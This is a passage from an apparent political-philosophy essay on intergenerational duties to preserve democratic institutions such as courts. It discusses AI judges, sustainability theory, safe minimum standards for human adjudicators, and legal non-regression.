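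Thompson largely avoids the problem, because his principle is that later citizens, whoever they are, should be able to govern themselves. In the Blog of the APA, González-Ricoy describes a similar solution that gives rights to future people as a type, and he thinks most philosophers believe the problem can be overcome. Both answers require accepting that a person can be wronged without being made worse off than she would otherwise have been. Someone who rejects that idea could still accept part of the duty, because institutions can fail within a decade or two, and many of the people who would suffer are children alive today.

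### Saving for just institutions

The American philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it or which generation they belonged to. Thompson explains that if these people are self-interested, they have no reason to save for later generations, because they can't change what earlier generations saved. Rawls could assume that they care about their children and grandchildren, but this concern fades after a few generations. He later required them to choose a principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed, which rules out inheriting a great deal and leaving nothing.

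For Rawls, the aim of saving is to establish and preserve just institutions. Once they are secure, a generation need not make its successors richer. Saving can also limit what a society does for its poorest living members. In Rawls's final statement of his principles, quoted in a handout from Pomona College (2015), inequalities must benefit the least advantaged in a way "consistent with the just savings principle". For example, a government could not close every law school to pay for higher benefits today if that would leave later generations without judges.

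Thompson thinks Rawls's later argument begins to look like trusteeship. But Rawls asks whether later people will have just institutions, while Thompson asks who will decide what is just. People can reasonably disagree about justice, and Thompson believes citizens should have a voice whether or not they hold the correct theory of justice.

### Domination between generations

Every generation limits what its successors can do. In *What's wrong with the presentist bias?*, Karnein (2023) observes that building New York City probably led to some deaths among people born much later, but few would call it an injustice to them. She thinks injustice begins when earlier people largely determine later lives instead of just affecting them. She calls this domination, and it happens when people have to spend a substantial amount of their energy on problems their predecessors caused.

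Karnein also thinks later people share responsibility for what they inherit. If someone openly poisoned a well 100 years ago and a person drinks from it today, the main fault may lie with whoever failed to put up a warning sign. She would judge the poisoner differently if he had knowingly left later people with nothing else to drink. The same reasoning applies to institutions. Citizens who leave an unjust law in force when a simple majority could repeal it are partly to blame, like the people who failed to put up the sign. Destroying the legislature's power to repeal laws is more like knowingly leaving later people with only a poisoned well.

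Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, objects that such a standard allows too much. He imagines a generation that inherits a thriving society and could maintain it with very little sacrifice, but runs down its infrastructure and environment to enjoy more consumption and leisure. It stops just before its successors would have to spend all their time and creative energy coping. Gardiner finds this outrageous and expects most readers to agree, although he doesn't offer a full theory of why it is wrong. His objection is to an earlier wording, in which later people had to spend "most of their creative energies" avoiding disaster. Less harm is enough to breach the 2023 wording, but a generation could still squander a great deal without breaching it.

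Karnein's test could also miss the loss of working institutions. A kind ruler whom nobody can remove might leave people with plenty of free time, and they would not be struggling with their predecessors' problems. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers would still call this domination, which they define as subjection to a power that people can't control. Karnein does discuss giving people ways to contest decisions, but as a means of reducing the risk of domination.

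### Burke, Cohen and the claims of the past

Edmund Burke, the British politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790, described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. On this view, each generation holds its institutions for a time and may repair them, but has no right to throw them away. Burke also thought that old institutions contain practical wisdom that no single generation could have worked out.

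In *Rights of Man*, his reply to Burke, Thomas Paine denied that the dead have authority over the living. Thomas Jefferson did the same in a 1789 letter to James Madison, and suggested that every constitution and law should expire after about 19 years. This is a strong objection to Burke, since dead partners can't change their minds when circumstances change. But it supports Thompson's argument, because if every generation is entitled to govern itself, no generation may take that power away from the next.

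Thompson does allow some inherited constraints. A rule that requires an election every four years binds people who never agreed to it, but without the rule they might lose control of their government. Jefferson's expiry date would also be hard to apply, because people are born every day, so one generation never replaces another all at once. If the rules for elections expired, whoever held office at the time could decide how people voted on the new ones. Thompson prefers a milder remedy for outdated rules, a constitutional convention that could change only the democratic process.

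The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different kind of conservatism. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. A lawyer might admit a new court would be slightly better and still think closing the old one would be a loss.

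It is less clear whether this gives the living a duty to anyone else. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) argues that people have reason to keep things they are attached to, because severing an attachment hurts. That explains why the living might want to keep an old court, but not why they would owe it to people who have never seen it. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that those who judge actions by their outcomes could count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Later people would then inherit something less valuable if the court closed, even though they had no attachment to it.

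Many inherited institutions were unjust, which is a problem for any argument for keeping them. Courts enforced slavery, and most legislatures excluded women until the twentieth century. Cohen defends a bias toward keeping only things of value, so his argument gives no reason to keep the exclusion. The objection is stronger against Burke, because excluded groups had little part in creating the wisdom he admired. He accepted gradual reform, like Britain's later changes to the House of Lords, but people without a vote can reasonably refuse to wait for it.

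Unjust inheritance is also a problem for Thompson's weaker version. If only men can vote now, leaving later citizens "as much capacity" as present citizens have could mean continuing to deny women the vote. But his argument starts from everyone who has to obey the laws, so it already condemns excluding women. He can therefore ask the living to preserve the power to correct an institution without asking them to preserve its faults.

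### Where the five grounds disagree

All five grounds imply that a generation would be wrong to wreck its courts for no good reason. They differ more in unusual cases. For each ground, the table gives a case that this ground would rule out, or at least count against, but that the other four could allow. The table uses the weaker version of Thompson's argument.

| Ground | Case |
| --- | --- |
| Democratic trusteeship | Over several decades, a fair-minded board of experts takes over taxation, until voters can no longer take it back |
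| Just savings | A country with weak courts keeps them as they are and spends the money it could have used to improve them |
| Domination | A generation builds a dam that most of its successors will have to maintain, and leaves them enough money to pay for the work |
| Burke's partnership | Citizens replace a flawed but working constitution all at once with a more democratic one that they can still amend |
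| Cohen's conservatism | After years of careful trials, a country replaces a well-loved old court with a slightly better new one |

The first case is closest to institutional erosion as defined here, because voters have lost the power to change who decides, even though taxes may be fair and people may be comfortable. Democratic trusteeship is therefore the best basis for a duty to protect institutions, but it has to be combined with the other arguments. Rawls gives a reason to improve weak courts, and Karnein explains why a vote is worth much less to people who must spend their lives maintaining somebody else's dam.

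### Could the duty entrench today's winners?

A ruling party could write its favourite policies into the constitution and claim that they benefit future generations. *What Has Posterity Ever Done for Me?*, a history of the idea of future generations, describes how politicians have used that idea to legitimise their own policies. In the Blog of the APA, González-Ricoy discusses Karnein's related worry that people who claim to represent future generations may use the role to further their own agenda, because the unborn can't contradict them.

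Democratic trusteeship forbids the simplest kind of entrenchment, such as a constitutional ban on raising taxes, because it takes a choice away from later voters. A ban on postponing elections is different because it protects their ability to choose. Restrictions are harder to judge when a government defends them as necessary for competent decisions. For example, it might close opposition newspapers on the grounds that false stories prevent voters from reaching an informed judgement. Thompson permits only constraints that really are necessary, but somebody has to decide which ones are, and those now in power will want to make that decision themselves.

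Thompson's tentative proposals would limit this danger. Official trustees could temporarily stop a measure that would seriously damage later citizens' democratic capacity. They could not overrule the legislature themselves, and independent judges would have to review their challenge. The trustees could be ordinary citizens, like those British Columbia chose more or less at random to consider changes to its electoral system. These limits depend on the judges staying independent. A government that had already captured its constitutional court, as Hungary's did, could use the trustees against its opponents.

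Gardiner thinks the future needs more protection than the present because living people, unlike the unborn, can overturn practices that threaten them. That is true of the living as a whole, but an opposition party can't overturn much while it is out of power. The risk that a government will use the duty as an excuse to entrench itself is therefore a good reason to limit the duty to protecting later citizens' ability to choose, rather than particular policies. It is a weaker reason to abandon the duty, since such a government can easily find another excuse.

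### When everyone alive agrees

Most irreversible changes hurt some living people, who can object for themselves. We can isolate what a duty to later citizens adds by considering a case in which nobody alive objects. Imagine a country with AI judges that are accurate, cheap and fair. Suppose everyone, including the children, fully understands what is proposed and freely agrees to transfer all judging to them. The country then closes its courts and law schools, and nobody, including parliament, keeps any power to replace the machines or change how they decide.

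If only the rights of living people matter, it is hard to say what is wrong with this. Each person may have had a right to a human judge, but each has given it up. Some may regret their choice in ten years, but Thompson regards short-sightedness about one's own future as more a failure of prudence than of morality. Some philosophers would answer that certain rights can't be given up, just as nobody can validly sell himself into slavery. But that objection concerns only the people who agreed, not those who come later.

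A child born a week after the vote never agreed to its outcome. If the country has ten million people and 100,000 births a year, after ten years about a million of its people will have had no say in the vote. The non-identity problem doesn't arise for the first of these children, because their mothers were already pregnant at the time of the vote.

Under democratic trusteeship, these children can fairly object that the people who voted for the transfer had control over judging and did not pass it on. Voters rarely choose judges directly, but they can usually decide, through their representatives, who may judge, what procedures apply and who hears appeals. Courts also settle disputes about elections, so control over judging affects control over the rest of government. The objection would stand even if the machines never made a mistake, because it is about who can change the system.

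The other grounds handle this case less well. Accurate and fair machines might satisfy Rawls's demand for just institutions. There would probably be no domination under Karnein's test, since nobody has to spend much energy on the machines, but there would be under Pettit's definition. The attachments that matter to Quigley count for less once everyone has agreed to give up the old courts. Burke would object that the living had got rid of something they shared with the unborn, but his argument would also count against sudden changes that later people would welcome and could reverse.

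The best defence of the transfer is that it protects later citizens from their own politicians. If parliament could replace the AI judges, so could an autocrat who controlled parliament, and human judges under his control might be far worse. But the country could protect its AI judges and still allow their removal, for example by requiring a large majority in two votes several years apart, and it could keep training enough people to replace them. This would cost money and leave some risk of capture. In return, later citizens could correct a flaw that nobody had noticed at the time of the transfer, or replace the AI judges if they disagreed with their ancestors about what justice requires.

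Democratic trusteeship therefore permits AI judges if later citizens have a realistic way to remove them. Its implications are less clear for a country whose courts are already corrupt. Irreversibly transferring judicial power to AI there might let people successfully challenge official decisions for the first time, while removing any chance they had of reforming the courts themselves. Thompson asks the living to leave later generations at least as much capacity as they have, but he doesn't explain how to weigh a gain in one kind of capacity against a loss in another.

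## What has to be conserved in an institution

Democratic trusteeship requires the living to leave later citizens at least as much capacity for self-government as they have themselves. This principle is too general to settle whether a government may replace a judge with software and keep the rest of the court. Environmental lawyers and economists have similarly argued for decades about how much of nature a generation may use up and what it must leave in return.

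### Three duties between generations

Edith Brown Weiss, a law professor at Georgetown University, treats the Earth as a trust. Weiss (1984), in *The Planetary Trust*, described each generation as a trustee for later people and also as a beneficiary, entitled to use what it holds. Her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations* developed this into three duties, which Weiss (2008), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, restates:

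- Conservation of options: each generation keeps natural and cultural resources diverse, so that later people can solve their own problems and pursue their own values.
- Conservation of quality: each generation passes the planet on in no worse condition than it received it.
- Conservation of access: each generation gives its members fair access to what earlier generations left, and keeps that access open for later ones.

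Weiss's 1992 chapter *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, published by United Nations University, uses an example to distinguish options from quality, since the two sound alike. A trustee holds shares in two energy companies and a computer company. If he swaps them for shares in worse companies in the same industries, the trust loses value but stays as diverse as before. If he puts everything into one oil company, the trust may be worth just as much, but it depends entirely on oil.

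These duties allow change. A generation may use up part of a resource if it leaves its successors enough knowledge and wealth to develop a substitute. In the United Nations University chapter, Weiss warns against turning concern for the future into "a blunt instrument to thwart proposals for change", and would limit that concern to damage that is very hard or impossible to reverse. She also says that when one generation lets quality fall, later generations must repair the damage, although they can borrow to spread the cost. Thompson's weaker version of trusteeship does not include a duty of repair.

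### From the planet to the courthouse

Applying the three duties to courts and elections extends Weiss's theory beyond its original subject. She includes cultural resources, and her list of likely violations mentions destroying libraries and knowledge essential to understanding "natural and social systems", but not courts or elections. Recent work on AI has also kept to the environment. *Environmental Slow AI* (Utz, 2026) uses the three duties to criticise the energy, water and data storage that generative AI consumes.

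Conserving options in institutions would mean keeping several workable ways to decide disputes and choose rulers. Most countries settle disputes through some mixture of judges, juries, tribunals, ombudsmen and mediators. If a ministry replaced them all with one excellent AI system, the decisions might be as good as before, but a flaw in the system would affect every dispute, and nobody else would be ready to take over the work. Keeping many separate courts would help less than it seems if they all relied on one company's model.

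Conserving quality would mean that decision-makers remain at least as independent as they are now and explain their decisions at least as well. A person who loses her case should be able to find out why from a decision-maker her opponent can't dismiss or reprogram.

Conserving access would mean keeping people equally able, in practice, to use courts and votes. For Weiss, this includes helping people too poor to use what they have inherited, so legal aid would count, as would a court counter for people without the internet. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that access to AI itself should be protected. AI systems learn from knowledge the public produced, they argue, so the benefits should be open to everyone, much as public libraries are. Unequal access could matter in court, where a tenant with a free chatbot may face a landlord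 with a much better one. But equally good chatbots would be of little use to either of them if nobody with authority heard the case.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A damaged forest often recovers if people leave it alone, but people maintain an institution by using it. A court that nobody uses for thirty years has no experienced judges left. A library can store its old judgments, but not the skill of weighing a witness's evidence. To preserve human judging, a country has to keep giving people real cases to decide, even when a machine could decide them more cheaply.

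The speed of change also affects institutions differently from the climate. Weiss argues that a changing climate need not leave later people worse off if it changes slowly, the direct damage is small and they inherit the means to adapt. Slow change gives institutions time to adapt too, but it is easier to miss. For example, a court can gradually lose its best-trained judges to retirement without anyone deciding that it should.

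More options are not always better, either. Two supreme courts with equal authority over an election could declare different winners. Similarly, the United Nations University chapter mentions some theoretical research in ecology suggesting that ecosystems become more fragile as they grow more complex. The duty should therefore protect fallback methods and separate bodies that can check each other, but leave one body with the final word on each dispute.

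Quality is also harder to measure in a court than in a river. Scientists can test water for nitrates and compare the result with last year's. But if the government loses a smaller share of its cases, judges may have become timid, or officials may have started obeying the law.

### Whether anything can replace human judgement

Economists count what a generation leaves behind as several kinds of capital, including machines, natural resources and people's skills. According to Neumayer (2013), in *Weak versus strong sustainability*, the central dispute is whether other kinds of capital can replace natural capital. Supporters of weak sustainability think they can, and supporters of strong sustainability think they can't. If N is the value of natural capital and M the value of everything people have made, the simplest versions of the two rules are:

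- weak sustainability: N + M must not fall
- strong sustainability: N must not fall, however much M grows

Suppose a country starts with 100 units each of natural and human-made capital and ends with 60 of natural and 150 of human-made. It passes the weak sustainability test because its total capital has risen from 200 to 210, but it fails the strong test because its natural capital has fallen.

Figge uses fishing to explain the strong view. More boats can't make up for a shortage of fish, because a boat is useful only if there are fish to catch. Some courts that use AI are in a similar position. Suppose software drafts 10,000 decisions a month and ten reviewers can each read 200 carefully. The court can check 2,000 drafts, and more software would only add to the unread drafts. In this court, software and human skill complement each other. In a court without reviewers, the software replaces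 people, and the question is whether it can do everything they did.

Nobody can settle that question today. Neumayer (2025), in *Resources, the environment, and economic growth*, argues that the environmental dispute depends on beliefs about future substitutes and technical progress that no evidence can disprove. Predictions about what AI judges could do in 2056 have the same problem. Language models already seem more consistent than individual judges, and it would be rash to assume they will never match a good judge's handling of an unusual case.

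But deciding what counts as a good judgment does not depend on such predictions. Suppose two AI systems give different answers on whether caring for a dying mother at home gives a tenant "good cause" to appeal late. A third system could break the tie, but somebody has to choose that system and decide what would count as a good answer. If citizens are to govern themselves, those decisions must eventually belong to people who understand the question and have to answer to the public. Making the software more accurate would not give it the authority to make them.

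Only some of the human skill in judging is irreplaceable. A country needs people who can oversee AI, correct it and take over from it if necessary. It can do without skill in finding precedents or drafting routine orders, much as it does without the skill of copying documents by hand. Economists often apply strong sustainability in a similar way, only to critical resources such as the ozone layer.

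People can relearn the skill of judging, so losing it is less final than the extinction of a species. But training a senior judge takes many years, and a disputed election has to be settled sooner than that. A country therefore needs a safe minimum of trained people before a crisis begins.

### Conditions that should come before any balancing

Governments usually decide how to use a technology by balancing interests, such as quick rulings against careful ones. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword thinks some conditions are too basic to balance in this way. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, ranks the responsibilities of regulators:

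1. They must protect the conditions that any human community needs, which he calls the commons.
2. They must respect the values that give their own community its identity.
3. They should find an acceptable balance between legitimate interests.

A higher responsibility always takes priority over a lower one. The commons includes what people need to survive, such as food, water and protection from disease. It also includes enough trust and predictability for people to plan, and the conditions that let them work out what is right and act on it.

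Brownsword explains this last part with an example from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She imagines an Athens whose laws guide behaviour so smoothly that citizens almost never do wrong, although they are mostly unaware of what the laws require and can't explain why their actions are good. Brownsword concludes that such laws have compromised the citizens' moral agency, even though the citizens behave well.

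Brownsword applies the ranking to medicine in *Regulating Automated Healthcare and Research Technologies* (2021). A hospital in California used a robot with a doctor on its screen to tell Ernest Quintana that he would soon die, which shocked his family. Brownsword asks whether their shock expressed a personal preference, a value of their community or a concern about the commons. A father who learns from a machine that he has lost custody of his children might raise the same question. If he merely prefers a human judge, a government can weigh that preference against the cost, but if the commons is at stake, saving money can't justify using the machine.

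Brownsword leaves the Quintana question open, but he warns that automation may damage the conditions for moral agency if it relieves professionals of moral responsibility. Judges have at least as much of that responsibility as doctors.

The ranking is less decisive for courts than it looks. In Pakistan, people who wait years for a ruling can hardly plan their lives, so delay also damages the commons. An AI assistant could shorten the delay but weaken judges' sense of responsibility. Both effects would concern the highest tier, and Brownsword accepts that his ranking does not resolve conflicts within a tier. The ranking is more useful as a checklist. *Law 3.0* proposes that a technological tool for regulation should need a "triple license" covering the global commons, the community's values and social acceptability. A popular and inexpensive system could still fail on either of the first two.

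### What individual rights depend on

*A Study of the Implications of Advanced Digital Technologies* (2019), which the legal scholar Karen Yeung wrote for the Council of Europe, gives three reasons why individual human rights may fail to protect people from digital systems. First, people often don't know that a system has assessed them, or can't tell whether it broke the law. Second, many of the harms are too small to be worth a complaint. If a faulty system costs each of 100,000 people €40, they lose €4 million between them, but few will spend weeks trying to get €40 back. Third, some systems harm things that people share, and no single person has a right to those things.

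One of her examples is software that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend if released. Criminal justice is supposed to serve several values, but the designers optimised the scores only for protecting the public. A prisoner can dispute his own score, but he can't easily make the public debate whether mercy or rehabilitation should also have counted. The Council of Europe study argues that citizens should take part in such choices.

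More broadly, Yeung argues that the combined effects of many systems could destroy the social and technical conditions that people need to exercise their rights. She calls these conditions a "democratic and moral fabric" and wants governments to look after it as well as prevent violations of particular rights. Her argument supports the accumulation argument's premise about combined effects.

Her standard is vague. Nobody can measure a moral fabric, and a government could defend almost any restriction as a way to protect it. The three duties make the standard easier to check, because an auditor can find out whether a second way of deciding cases exists, whether people receive real reasons and whether a poor person can afford to appeal.

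### Four test cases

An institution's form is its offices, titles and procedures, while its function is what people can do through it, such as get a reasoned decision from someone independent, challenge that decision or replace those who govern. The table applies each standard to four imaginary cases. The verdicts on the commons and on shared foundations are inferences from Brownsword's and Yeung's general arguments.

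| Standard | AI drafts and a judge signs | AI decides small claims and humans hear appeals | Thirty years later, few humans can hear those appeals | An AI-aided citizens' assembly replaces a failing council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options | Met while judges can still write their own rulings | Met while enough human judges remain | Not met | Met only if elections can return |
| Quality | Met if the judge really decides | Met if people get real reasons and an independent appeal | Not met on appeal | Could improve, if nobody can steer the AI |
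| Access | Probably better, because rulings come sooner | Better if people can afford to appeal | Not met | Worse for people who lose their vote |
| Weak sustainability | Met if rulings are as good | Met if results are as good | Could still be met | Met if decisions are as good |
| Strong sustainability | Met while judges keep their skill | Met for now, but at risk | Not met | Probably met, because citizens practise deciding |
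| The commons | Safe if the judge takes responsibility | Probably safe, so each community can choose | In doubt | Probably safe, so each community can choose |
| Shared foundations | Depends on what all the courts are doing | Needs someone to watch the total effect | Not met | Needs public control over the AI's values |
| Form and function | Form kept, function uncertain | Form changed, function mostly kept | Form kept, function largely lost | Form lost, function uncertain |

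A ruling that an AI drafted and a judge signed looks the same as one the judge wrote herself. A judge who signs 60 drafts in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including the time to review the evidence. She is still the one deciding if she forms her own view before she sees the draft and rewrites it when the two differ. Reason-giving is the easiest part of judging to lose, because a model can write convincing reasons for a result that the judge reached on other grounds. The losing party will then appeal against an argument that had nothing to do with the decision. Under weak sustainability, this would be acceptable if the results were as good, but it would still fail the duty of quality.

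The small-claims system changes the form much more, and may still leave people better off. Suppose it decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 5% wrong, whereas judges used to get 8% wrong. If one in ten of the wrong decisions is overturned on appeal, 4,500 mistakes remain, compared with 7,200 under the judges at the same rate. Yeung's concern is who bears those 4,500 mistakes. They could all fall on tenants whose landlords use a standard contract that the system misreads, with each tenant losing too little to bother appealing. A cheap first decision also doesn't guarantee access to a human judge on appeal, because nobody will pay a £200 fee to recover £150.

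The appeal also depends on a person willing to overrule the machine. European data protection law restricts decisions made by software alone and, where it allows them, provides for human intervention. Brownsword thinks this relies on bold assumptions about how confident those people will be. A reviewer who has seen the system get 95 cases out of 100 right may well doubt herself when she disagrees with it.

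Suppose a statute gives people the right to appeal an AI system's decisions to a human judge. Twenty judges hear 2,000 appeals a year and each works 1,600 hours, so they have 16 hours per appeal. Thirty years later, people still have that right, but all 20 judges have retired and the court has trained only five replacements, who have four hours per appeal. The replacements also learned the law mostly from the system's decisions, so they may repeat its mistakes.

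This could meet the standard of weak sustainability if the system had become accurate enough, which is a good reason not to rely on that standard alone. A defender of automation might prefer to openly replace the human appeal with a second, independent AI system. That could catch more errors than five overworked judges do, but citizens would still have lost the people they need to decide what counts as an error. It is less clear that the commons would suffer, because people would still make moral decisions at home, at work and in politics. Losing their judges would not turn them into Vallor's Athenians.

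The court could have prevented most of this by sending a random 5% of small claims to human judges from the start. At four hours each, those 5,000 claims would need about 13 full-time judges. The judges would stay in practice, and the court could compare their decisions with the system's. Keeping the option open would also mean that some claimants wait longer for a ruling.

The citizens' assembly is the opposite case, because the form disappears but the function might improve. Suppose a city's council has uncontested seats and rarely explains its decisions. The city replaces it with 100 residents, chosen at random each year, who use AI to summarise evidence and draft proposals. They might deliberate better than the council and publish better reasons. But in a city of 200,000 adults, someone who spends 50 years of adult life there has only about a 2.5% chance of ever serving. Everyone has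 the same chance, but most people would lose their vote and never serve. They would need another way to remove the people in charge, such as a referendum that could dismiss the assembly or bring back the council.

It makes sense to protect an institution's function before its form, since a court that offers appeals to a human in name only is worth less than an unfamiliar assembly that citizens can control. But a familiar form makes some abuses easier to spot, because people notice a cancelled election much sooner than a decline in judges' skill. An autocrat who abolishes a council can also claim that its replacement works better. A government that wants to abandon a form should therefore have to show in advance that the function will survive. For example, a city could run a new assembly beside its council for several years, then let voters decide which to keep.

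## Setting a threshold before the loss is irreversible

A government that wants to abolish a council has to announce it, which gives opponents a chance to demand proof that the replacement will work. Gradual erosion gives them no such chance, because a court that loses a few experienced judges each year, and uses a little more software to make up for them, may never face a decision that seems worth arguing about. Somebody therefore has to set a threshold in advance, which is a level of some measured quantity at which a limit, review or reversal is required.

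### Why gradual loss is hard to see

A threshold is useful even though any particular number will look arbitrary. If a court can manage with 700 judges, it can presumably manage with 699, and someone who wants to stop at 700 can't explain why one judge matters so much. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but they still make drivers safer. Without a threshold, officials decide on each cut separately, and each time they see a definite saving and a negligible harm.

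People also forget what they have lost. In a 1995 essay, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured any decline from there, which left out earlier losses. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome.

A rule meant to catch gradual decline can fail if its baseline keeps resetting. Suppose a rule orders a review of a court whenever the number of judges falls 15% below its level when the current chief justice took office. The number falls by 5% a year, and each chief justice serves for three years. Each of them sees a fall of about 14%, so no review ever happens, and after nine years the court has lost 37% of its judges. With a fixed baseline, the review would have come in the fourth year.

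A court that is about to adopt AI should first test how well its judges decide cases without it. Ten years later, it may have no judges left who work without AI. Fisheries scientists can sometimes estimate the past size of a fish stock from catch records, but courts rarely record how well their judges decide cases unaided, so a court probably couldn't work this out later.

### Four kinds of threshold

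Thresholds can restrict different things:

- A floor on function sets the least an institution must be able to do, such as decide all urgent cases for a month without AI.
- A limit on the rate of change restricts how fast it may alter its work, for example by letting a court automate only one type of case a year.
- A test of reversibility requires it to show that it could go back, perhaps through a yearly drill with the system switched off.
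- A shift in the burden of proof changes who has to persuade whom. Past a stated level, the agency must show that its system is safe, whereas before that its critics had to show harm.

Each of these safeguards has a weakness on its own. An institution can fall to its minimum acceptable level before anyone has prepared a response. A limit on the rate of change allows a slow decline to continue indefinitely. For example, a court that loses 3% of its judges a year will lose about 30% in twelve years. Staff can prepare for a drill they know is coming. And how strict a burden of proof is in practice depends on who judges the evidence.

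Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend safety thresholds triggered by what AI systems become capable of. These would be useful for dangerous models, but they would miss much institutional erosion. A modest model can do more damage in a court that has dismissed its clerks than a powerful one does in a court that kept them. Peterson's critical scale, which caps the share of decisions that go through an automated system, comes closer, but it still measures the deployment, whereas a floor measures the condition of the court itself.

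### When a shrinking court should act

Suppose a court system has 1,000 trained adjudicators and needs 700 to run without AI. Each year it loses 5% of those who remain and doesn't replace them. After six years it has 735, and after seven it has 698, which is too few to run without AI.

By then it is too late to start recruiting. If training takes five years, the court will be down to about 540 people before the first trainees are ready. It has to act five years before it reaches the floor:

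alarm level = floor / (1 − yearly loss)^(years needed to respond)

In this example, the threshold is 700 / 0.95^5, or about 905 adjudicators, and the court reaches it in just under two years. To stay at 700 once it has fallen to that level, the court needs 35 new adjudicators a year, and the first 35 have to begin training when the court reaches the threshold.

At 905, the court would look healthy. It would still have nine-tenths of its staff and about 200 more people than it needs, and a finance minister would probably call for further cuts. The alarm level is also very sensitive to the assumptions:

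| Change to the example | Floor | Yearly loss | Years needed to respond | Alarm level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 700 | 5% | 5 | 905 |
| Filings rise by 10% | 770 | 5% | 5 | 995 |
| Adjudicators out of practice decide 10% fewer cases without AI | 778 | 5% | 5 | 1,005 |
| The budget and recruitment take two more years | 700 | 5% | 7 | 1,002 |
| Staff leave faster | 700 | 8% | 5 | 1,062 |

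In the last three rows, the alarm level is above 1,000, so the court would already be late on the first day. The 905 in the first row applies only if everyone responds immediately, which governments seldom do.

### The safe minimum standard

In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for natural resources. He thought that some stocks, such as a species or a layer of soil, have a critical zone in which stopping and reversing their decline becomes uneconomical. His standard was that society should keep the stock above that zone, even if nobody can say what it will be worth. In 1978 the economist Richard Bishop added an exception for cases where the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large.

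Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require a figure for the value of human judges in 2056, which nobody has. Under the safe minimum standard, the court by default keeps enough human judges that it could still recover, and anyone who wants to go below that number has to show that keeping them costs too much. An AI deployment could go ahead as long as the court stayed above that minimum.

That level may be lower than the number the court needs to function. Suppose the court has shrunk to 300 adjudicators, and each can supervise one trainee at a time. If they all start training someone at once, the court will have about 530 people after five years and more than 900 after ten. Because it can recover, it might meet Ciriacy-Wantrup's standard, but it couldn't run without AI for over five years. The court therefore needs the higher floor of 700 as well.

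Bishop's exception is deliberately vague because he left society to decide which costs are unacceptable. He first defended the standard with a game in which society tries to limit its worst possible loss. In 1991 he and Richard Ready showed that a slight change to the game reversed the conclusion, so the case for the standard now depends more on fairness to later generations than on game theory.

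The cost seems bearable for the court in the example. The 700 adjudicators could hear real cases every day while remaining available in case the software failed, so the extra cost is the difference between their salaries and the price of having software do the same work. A poor country might still reasonably find that too much if the money could halve the waiting time for everybody else.

### Precaution and the cost of waiting

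The precautionary principle also applies before anyone has proof of harm. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a threat of serious or irreversible damage justifies cost-effective protection even without full scientific certainty. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids too much. A regulator that takes years to approve a drug protects patients from side effects but also lets some of them die of the disease. If every serious risk justifies a ban, the principle rules out both approving the drug and withholding it.

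The harm from delay can be large. In the JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan, the AI assistant increased the number of cases resolved by 1,848 a year in a district with median exposure. At that rate, waiting three years for proof that the assistant did not harm judges' skills would have meant about 5,500 fewer resolved cases in such a district.

Sunstein does accept a narrower principle for irreversible harm, under which it can be worth giving something up to keep an option open. A ban on JudgeGPT would fail this test, because the courts can get most of the protection while giving up less. They could let some judges use the assistant while others work without it, and refuse any contract that would be hard to leave. Going without the assistant can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a pensioner dies before her appeal is heard.

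### Malta's judges and the rule against going backwards

Non-regression, a principle familiar from environmental law, forbids lowering an existing level of protection. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied it to judicial independence in *Repubblika v Il-Prim Ministru* (2021). Under Malta's 1964 constitution, the prime minister could choose anyone with the required qualifications to be a judge, and this system was still in place when Malta joined the EU. In 2016 Malta added a committee to assess candidates. The prime minister could still appoint someone the committee had not recommended, but had to explain the choice to parliament.

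Repubblika, a Maltese association that campaigns for the rule of law, sued in April 2019, claiming that several judges appointed since 2013 had been very active in the governing party. The Court held that a member state may not change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law. But Malta won, because the 2016 committee had strengthened judicial independence. The Court accepted the prime minister's remaining power on the understanding that he would use it only in exceptional circumstances and always give reasons. The Shift News' *EU court ruling on judicial appointments leaves door open for future claims* reports that constitutional scholars were disappointed the judgment was not bolder.

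The Court compared Malta's law with the country's own earlier law, which makes it harder for the baseline to shift because anyone can look up what a constitution said in 1964, even if nobody remembers how it worked. On its own, this test would be too easy to pass for a country that started with weak courts. The Court therefore also applied a minimum standard, under which the rules must not give people reasonable doubts about whether judges are independent.

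An AI deployment could fail that standard even if no minister tells a judge what to decide, because the Court's case law also covers indirect influence. A justice ministry that buys, configures and updates the assistant that drafts every judgment could use it to influence judges indirectly. Applying the standard to AI is an inference, since the Maltese case did not involve software.

Non-regression is much weaker against drift. The judgment bars states from adopting rules that undermine judicial independence. A law that abolished appeals to a human judge might well breach this duty. But if the right to appeal stays in force while the judges who hear appeals retire, parliament has adopted no new rule to challenge. To apply here, non-regression would have to protect an institution's actual capacity as well as its laws.

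The principle could also discourage experiments. A court might hesitate to try having two people review every AI draft if it could never drop the second reviewer. Trials with a fixed end date should therefore not raise the baseline.

### What democracy indices can detect

The best-known measurements of institutional decline cover whole countries. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project, asks more than 4,200 experts to rate political institutions. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. In 2005 the numbers were 12 and 27.

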